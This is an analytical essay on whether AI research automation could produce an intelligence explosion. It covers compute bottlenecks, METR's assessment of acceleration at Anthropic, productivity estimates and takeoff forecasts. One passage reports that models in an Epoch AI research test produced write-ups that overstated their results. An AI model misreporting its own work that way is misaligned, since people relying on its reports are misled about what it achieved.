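Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a company whose AI can fully replace its researchers but whose stock of chips never grows. If σ is above 1, the shortage of chips stops mattering in the long run, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the company starts out spending equally on labour and computing power, infinitely many extra researchers would only double its research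 effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if improvements became easier to find as software got better. In that case a fixed team of humans could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor, comes from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. The companies were OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased the amount they used per employee by an even larger factor. This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

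The result reverses if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Researchers who experiment on a small model may learn little about one a thousand times larger, so Whitfill and Wu also tried counting experiments at close to full size. When the frontier training run grows tenfold, each of these experiments needs ten times as much computing power. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power got cheaper. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that extra AI researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

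More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit, because they increase what the chips used for experiments and those used for the frontier run can do by the same factor. Learning from small experiments helps more. If a model a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, the company can run a thousand times as many tests. But that gain happens only once, so it doesn't change whether progress keeps accelerating. For that, AI would have to get steadily better at predicting large results from small ones. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve these predictions, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

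Neither estimate of σ is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they set it at a third of training computing power for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant, which is a serious problem for the second estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. A different fixed ratio would not change σ, but a ratio that shifted over the decade would.

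#### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the available data cannot settle the dispute. Companies borrow ideas from academics, for example, and nobody knows how much computing power academics used to find them. The standard model also has no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

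Researchers have proposed several experiments that AI companies could run. A company could give its researchers computing budgets of random size and compare the improvements they find. It could take algorithms that worked in small training runs and check how many still work in larger ones. It could also vary algorithms and training data separately, to measure how much apparent software progress comes from better data. These tests are expensive at frontier scale because each takes as much computing power as a frontier training run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour in place of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

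In a staff survey reported in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep their best coding agents for three months. Labour and chips can therefore partly replace each other at the present mix. The survey result is weak evidence about a company with a thousand times as much AI labour, where an additional agent might have no chips to experiment on. OpenAI has cautioned that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine how fast experiments run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

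Better algorithms might let capabilities rise without much larger training runs, in which case experiments may not need to grow much either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. But it may take a great many experiments to find an algorithm that lets the final run use little computing power, and the large share of OpenAI's computing power that went to experiments is consistent with this.

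If experiments and labour are strict complements, a takeoff driven by software alone can't happen, because progress would depend on the supply of chips, which takes years of manufacturing and construction to expand. A weaker bottleneck would still allow a burst of rapid progress. In the intermediate case, where σ is 1, Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r fall below 1, so acceleration would not last. But if computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, a thousandfold increase in labour would still multiply that effort by ten. If researchers did not duplicate one another's work, a year of progress would at first take about five weeks.

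### The length of training runs

A new model can't help with research until its developer has trained it, and Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. If every round of improvement needs a new run, the time between generations has a minimum, which, as Ord showed, rules out a vertical asymptote. Progress could still be very fast, because researchers would keep finding improvements during each run and put them all into the next model. But if each run took at least three months, six generations would take at least a year and a half, even if the AI researchers could design all six in a few weeks.

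Such a delay would give safety researchers a predictable interval between systems. It would also make each step larger, so tests on the previous model would be a weaker guide to the next one.

Developers can get around the limit by training more efficiently, so that a model reaches a given ability sooner. Doubling efficiency, for example, cuts a three-month run to six weeks. They can also keep improving a model after pretraining, its initial training on text. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses figures OpenAI has published on how well its models predict text after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differ little on this measure, so nearly all the progress between them seems to have come from later training and the shift to models that reason at length.

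Pretraining has improved substantially again since GPT-5.3, so later training has not replaced it. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either workaround can go. It seems training time would stretch a takeoff from weeks to many months or longer, but not prevent it.

### Tasks that resist automation

If a research project has ten steps of equal length and AI learns to do nine of them instantly, the project takes a tenth as long, but further improvement at those nine steps saves no more time. The standard model leaves out this bottleneck because it adds up all research labour into one quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the model therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

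Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work on those tasks that a given stock of chips can do. Each has its own returns to research effort, and both returns must be above 1 for acceleration to last. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

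In this model, progress can accelerate even though AI never takes over every task. As the share of tasks left to humans shrinks, the same researchers concentrate on fewer tasks and finish each one faster. The acceleration therefore depends on how quickly that share shrinks. Tadepalli estimated that rate from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months, and from the range of times that different tasks take people.

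| | Estimated returns | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of them, so slow gains in efficiency are a more likely obstacle than tasks AI can't do. The model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments or training could prevent an explosion even where the simulations produce one.

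The capability estimate also assumes that METR's tasks resemble real AI research. The futurist Ramez Naam questioned this assumption in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion. Benchmarks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about four hours. On research tasks inside OpenAI, the company's models reached that success rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks were different, but a sixteenfold gap is large. In November, he added in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

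Slow growth would weaken Tadepalli's estimate more than a low starting point would. The returns to capability are proportional to the growth rate of the time horizon, so they would fall below 1 if the horizon for real research grew at less than about 30 percent of the assumed rate. OpenAI's figures show uneven progress. Between March and October, its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

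Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts". Suppose two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves and then stops falling until somebody improves the other. Some components also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can check results easily, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

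A task that resists automation therefore delays a takeoff, but it may also make the takeoff more abrupt. In the ten-step project, automating a ninth step cuts the work from a fifth of its original length to a tenth, and automating the last step removes the remaining human delay. If the hardest skill comes last, people will have extra years to prepare but much less time to react once AI learns it.

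### Scarce data

AI models have learned mostly from internet text and experts' examples. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. One researcher cited by Cunningham and colleagues argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, more efficient algorithms would help less. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite work finding that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make the shortage matter less.

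AI can produce its own training data when it can check its own answers. A model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Much of AI research suits this method, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the program improved. The method works less well in biology, where an experiment on cells takes time however quickly an AI thinks, and the result may be ambiguous.

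Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones stayed near their old trend. In that case, a shortage of data would delay superhuman ability in fields like biology, where feedback is slow, without preventing a very fast rise in mathematics, programming and perhaps hacking. The delay could also end suddenly if the narrow system discovered an algorithm that learns well from little data.

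### How strong is the feedback loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop can already sustain itself without more chips or people. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and that effort produces better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating if the three links multiply to more than 1:

returns to research effort × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1

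They set the returns to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments have all roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and put the last link at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Nobody has measured the middle link properly, so they calculated the threshold it would have to reach, which is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index must therefore make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

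The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the effect, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

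This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If all of the fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each point would have been worth about 19 percent, well over the threshold. The assumed tripling of efficiency matters just as much. At the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, a tenfold gain per year across the whole development process, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, and a 9 percent gain would be enough. The threshold would also be lower if recent models took less computing power to train than outsiders assume, because reaching the same score with less computing power requires better algorithms. Tadepalli also finds that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all other inputs combined.

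Naam is more sceptical. In his September post he concluded that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. With Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Much of this difference could come from different estimates of how much AI helps today. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If those figures replace the fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

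Naam also points out in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026) that more AI activity has so far produced much smaller gains in useful work. Token use per researcher at OpenAI had risen 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran had grown by only about 60 percent. The 124-fold rise exaggerates the contrast, since the typical researcher used agents only sparingly at the start of the year. A count of experiments also misses any improvement in their quality. Still, the figures are what one would expect if something other than AI labour, such as chips or human attention, limited the number of experiments.

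#### The assumption that divides the two sides

The main disagreement is about how much research speeds up when software efficiency doubles. Those who think an explosion is likely assume that, once research is fully automated, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, and that progress speeds up nearly in proportion or more. On the figures Chan and colleagues use, twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues' 9 percent implies that today, while people still do part of the work, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 50 percent. Full automation could change that figure, so their result does not rule out a later explosion.

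Naam doubts the assumption even for fully automated research. He argues that extra agents help a company solve many problems sooner but add little to its ability to solve harder ones. In the best experiments he found, each doubling of the number of agents brings at most the same gain as the last, and often a smaller one. To show why this matters, both rows of the table assume that the number of AI researchers doubles whenever efficiency does, and that each doubling of efficiency takes 50 percent more research than the last.

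| Months needed for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research output doubles with the number of researchers | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Each doubling of researchers adds the same fixed amount of output | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 1.27 |

In the second row, progress speeds up briefly and then slows for good. We can't tell which row is right from the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem because, as Naam says, that number shows how many agents OpenAI ran, not how much each additional one contributed.

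Naam's evidence is strongest against the idea that copies of today's models could sustain an explosion by numbers alone. It is weaker against a loop in which each generation is also smarter, and Davidson expects most of the progress to come from that loop. Naam replies that it would probably need repeated conceptual breakthroughs, and that large numbers of agents have not shown they can supply them. Evidence from inside the companies could narrow the disagreement. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, but the company redacted the analysis behind that finding.

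## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI is probably the main reason.

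### What METR measured

METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power used for training and of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of data, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes.

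The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, says the company made as much progress on these benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

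METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff who worked on the project now think that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. They had not expected this, because diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power should make it hard to double the pace unless some other input grows a great deal. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

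### How much does the estimate depend on the analysis?

Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that nobody outside Anthropic can use, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would also fit a different account, in which progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

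In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports a similar objection from Ord, who points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run and that larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for this, Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4 times. For example, suppose Anthropic's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the past year. If 5 of those points came from one unusually large run, the other 14 are 1.4 times the old rate.

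METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. This does not fully answer Ord, because computing power can follow its long-run trend and still arrive in one big step, which would steepen a trend line fitted to a single year of models. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has a better reply, saying that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

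METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version still gave roughly a doubling. Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced.

Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, in which case its growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low and the doubling partly reflects a weak baseline. Or its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

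The index could overstate or understate how much AI progress has sped up. It consists of tasks that are easy to grade, such as programming problems with a right answer, and progress on work that is harder to grade may have sped up less. An index built from test scores can also miss a change in what AI can do. METR found that AI's mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even though AI has started to solve Millennium Prize problems.

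### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR's best guess, which it regards as very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It arrived at this figure by judging which explanations fit the evidence. It first ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, then concluded that hiring, new data and a large research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

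If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, it is making progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not twice as fast. If the old rate was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI contributed 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, so the rate without that contribution would have been about 1.2. AI's full effect would be somewhat larger if it was already helping before October 2025, because the old rate would include that help.

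Most of the evidence for the 80 percent is secret, but METR could describe some of it. Staff said AI had sped up their own areas a lot. One told METR that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The timing also fits, because the acceleration seems to begin in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Researchers in several parts of the training process also reported early signs of Claude contributing on its own.

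The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a better training method could have made Claude good at long programming tasks and also kept raising its scores, without Claude doing any of the research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up earlier on three of four measures of capability, seemingly because developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump in capability, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

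### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. The findings did depend on the removed information, which included most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure and the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

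Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said he agreed with many of its conclusions.

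Outsiders can therefore examine the rise in test scores but not the evidence that mattered most to METR. Even the full text might not settle the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. The public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal.

The assessment did provide one check on Anthropic's statements. In August the company had reported publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR compared that risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private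 numbers. Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed its own early-warning threshold of two years' progress in one year.

### How eight times the code becomes less than twice the research

Companies have published much larger figures than METR's, but most measure output or activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

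Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked out what an eightfold increase could mean for research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so he treated research output as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning, reading results and talking to colleagues. If researchers used to spend half their time on each, a standard economic formula is:

research output = √(code × other work)

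With eight times as much code and no more of the other work, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

Research as a whole speeds up less than individual researchers do, because it also needs computing power, which AI assistance does not supply. Greenblatt has suggested that the overall pace rises roughly with researchers' productivity to the power 0.55. Under that formula, making each researcher 2.8 times as productive makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

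Both steps assume that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. The table shows what happens if it is worth less.

| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Output per researcher | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each line is worth as much as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
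| AI needs 1.5 times as many lines, and half the code has almost no value | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

The 1.83 in the second row is a rough estimate from a METR experiment with ten developers, whose code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. The third row is based on an objection from Kwa's colleague Nate Rush that AI makes low-value code easy to produce. A researcher might ask an agent for an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, even though the project hardly needs it.

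But longer code can't explain the whole increase. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Kwa thinks the newer models don't write much wordier code than earlier ones, so most of the later rise should be real additional code, though its value is unknown.

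His result depends little on whether coding can substitute for other research work. If the two are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, coding must have become about 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code, because researchers would have moved most of their time to other work. Output per researcher then rises by a factor of 2.7. If they are substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, researchers spend more time coding, so coding needs to be only about 5 times as fast, and output rises by a factor of 2.9. Anthropic could help show which case is right by reporting how its researchers divide their time. They would spend about 17 percent of their time coding in the first case and 83 percent in the second.

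After allowing for these problems, Kwa gives a central estimate that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. With Greenblatt's exponent, that makes research about 1.65 times as fast, close to the 1.6 that METR's 80 percent implies. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the exponent is a guess, and Kwa used data from several months earlier.

Two other figures from Anthropic measure how much its models have improved, not how much faster research has become. Tom's Hardware reports that on the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The original code must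 have run far below the speed the hardware allows, so a company can't expect a similar gain on code its engineers have already tuned.

### Why staff overestimate the gain

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. With Greenblatt's exponent, a true twelvefold gain would make research nearly four times as fast, well above even the threefold speedup that METR considers possible. METR calls the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

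Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines the fourfold productivity gain that staff had reported in April. On a straightforward reading, a gain that large means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and while thinking. The post considers that very unlikely.

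People report how much faster they do their tasks, but what matters is how much more valuable their work has become. METR asked 349 technical workers about both between February and April 2026, and the median reported gain was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff gave the smallest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about earlier research on such overestimates. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

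The earlier research was a METR trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from large projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most chose a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. They actually took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use it, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*.

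The slowdown was measured with tools that are now far out of date. Participants in METR's 2026 survey thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. The developers' mistake is still relevant, because it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI has helped them.

METR ran another trial in late 2025, but such experiments are becoming harder to do. Working without AI takes more and more extra effort, which raises the cost of running a trial. The tasks may also leave out work that is worth doing only because AI makes it easy, since developers have little reason to propose such work for a trial that may forbid them to use AI.

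Asking people what they would give up avoids some of these difficulties. In its November survey, OpenAI asked its researchers what share of their team they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent. If six people with agents get as much done as ten without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive, far less than 12 times. These answers are still opinions, but people may answer more carefully when they have to imagine losing colleagues.

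### Why DeepMind saw no speed-up

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code during this period, and over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code by May. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of the pace of research. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind, which may have taken up much of the time saved.

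Both companies may have described themselves correctly. Anthropic may use AI more effectively, or its doubling may owe more to catching up than METR thinks. Google DeepMind may also have changed since October. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered on 29 November in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He gave no measurement to compare with the October report, so his remark is weaker evidence than the steady index, but it does make the report a poor guide to the company's current situation.

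### Can AI do the research by itself?

AI performs much worse when it has to do original research without help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI can invent one.

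In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both.

These tests are compatible with METR's finding because they measure something different. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. An assistant that quickly tries ten ideas is useful even if it can't tell which one is important, as long as a researcher can. McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The tests are evidence that people can't yet hand over the work, but AI could still be doubling the speed of research while people stay in charge.

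Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's AI research and development AI has taken over. It grades each part of that work from level 0 (no AI involved) to level 5 (AI works fully autonomously). At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The share of work at level 4 rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. No part of the work had reached level 5.

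Even if AI instantly did the quarter of the work it leads, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, because the rest would still take 74 percent of the original time. So if AI is responsible for most of METR's doubling, it must also be speeding up the work that people still lead. This is plausible, since more than 90 percent of Anthropic's AI research now involves AI at least as a collaborator.

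AI agents are also getting better at longer tasks. At OpenAI, their estimated success rate on research tasks that take people four to eight hours rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. This progress is getting harder to measure. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it estimated that the model could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving too few that it couldn't do to show the limit of its ability.

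The same difficulty appears in the title of METR's 20 November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. If developers can no longer distinguish one strong model from the next, they could miss a further acceleration when it begins to matter most.

### Does a twofold pace point to a hard takeoff?

Doubling the pace of progress once does not produce a hard takeoff. If Anthropic's progress stayed at twice the old rate, the next three years would bring six years' worth of progress. If the pace doubled again in each later year, they would bring 2, 4 and 8 years' worth, or 14 in total. The two paths are identical during the first year, which is all METR could observe.

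A doubling could also come from a feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself. In a reactor like Yudkowsky's, a chain reaction that would die out by itself still multiplies the neutrons supplied by a steady outside source. Suppose that each unit of progress made by people and extra chips lets AI add half a unit, which lets it add a quarter, and so on. The total approaches two units, so progress would be twice as fast as without AI, even though the loop would have only half the strength it needs to sustain itself. These numbers are only illustrative, but METR's result is compatible in this way with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop is still below its threshold.

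METR saw reasons to think the pace could rise further. Some growth rates had increased recently, and AI was taking over more research tasks. METR found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic improvements would stop progress in the next 12 months. Its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it has little confidence in that forecast. It says it can't rule out a much faster pace within six months.

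The next few measurements will therefore be more informative than the first. If the pace is still about double in late 2027, after AI has taken over much more of the work, people or chips are probably limiting progress. If the pace has doubled again, in less time than the first doubling took, that would be much stronger evidence for an intelligence explosion. Safety researchers can't wait for that result before changing their plans, because even at a constant twofold pace, a system that the old trend put four years away would arrive in two.

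## How fast a takeoff do forecasters expect?

Within a week of METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates for automated AI research one to three years earlier. Like most AI forecasts, these are about when AI will reach a milestone. Few forecasters estimate how long AI would then take to become superintelligent, which determines whether a takeoff is hard. Someone could expect fully automated AI research in 2027 and superintelligence ten years later, or could expect automated research only in 2045 but superintelligence within a month of it.

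### AI 2027 and the November 2026 update

The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which the AI of a fictional company, OpenBrain, gradually takes over the company's research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the dates. AI agents improve slowly until the end of 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, pass the human level around the middle of the year, and reach superintelligence by early 2028. The US government starts bringing AI companies under its influence in early 2027, and at about the same time China steals the leading American model.

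AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* breaks this rise into milestones. A superhuman coder can do the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, and the next milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher. The forecasters wrote that they had to rely partly on intuition because there was too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

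AI 2027 is named for the year its forecasters thought advanced AI was most likely to arrive. Their median dates were later, because it could arrive many years after 2027 but only a little before. Astral Codex Ten suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, so about one outcome in five would be faster.

By November 2026, AI seemed to be speeding up progress earlier than in the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The group's reconstruction of the scenario with its model reached that pace only around April 2027, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report. Three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had shortened their forecasts only slightly. Even under Kokotajlo's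 assumptions, the most aggressive, the model's probability of such a pace by November had been below 4 percent.

All the forecasters in the November update now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that their next milestone, AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. That is not much lower than the chance they give the first milestone, so they must often expect the second to follow within months.

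They estimated the date of the first milestone in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments to run) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's contribution to research per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
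| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

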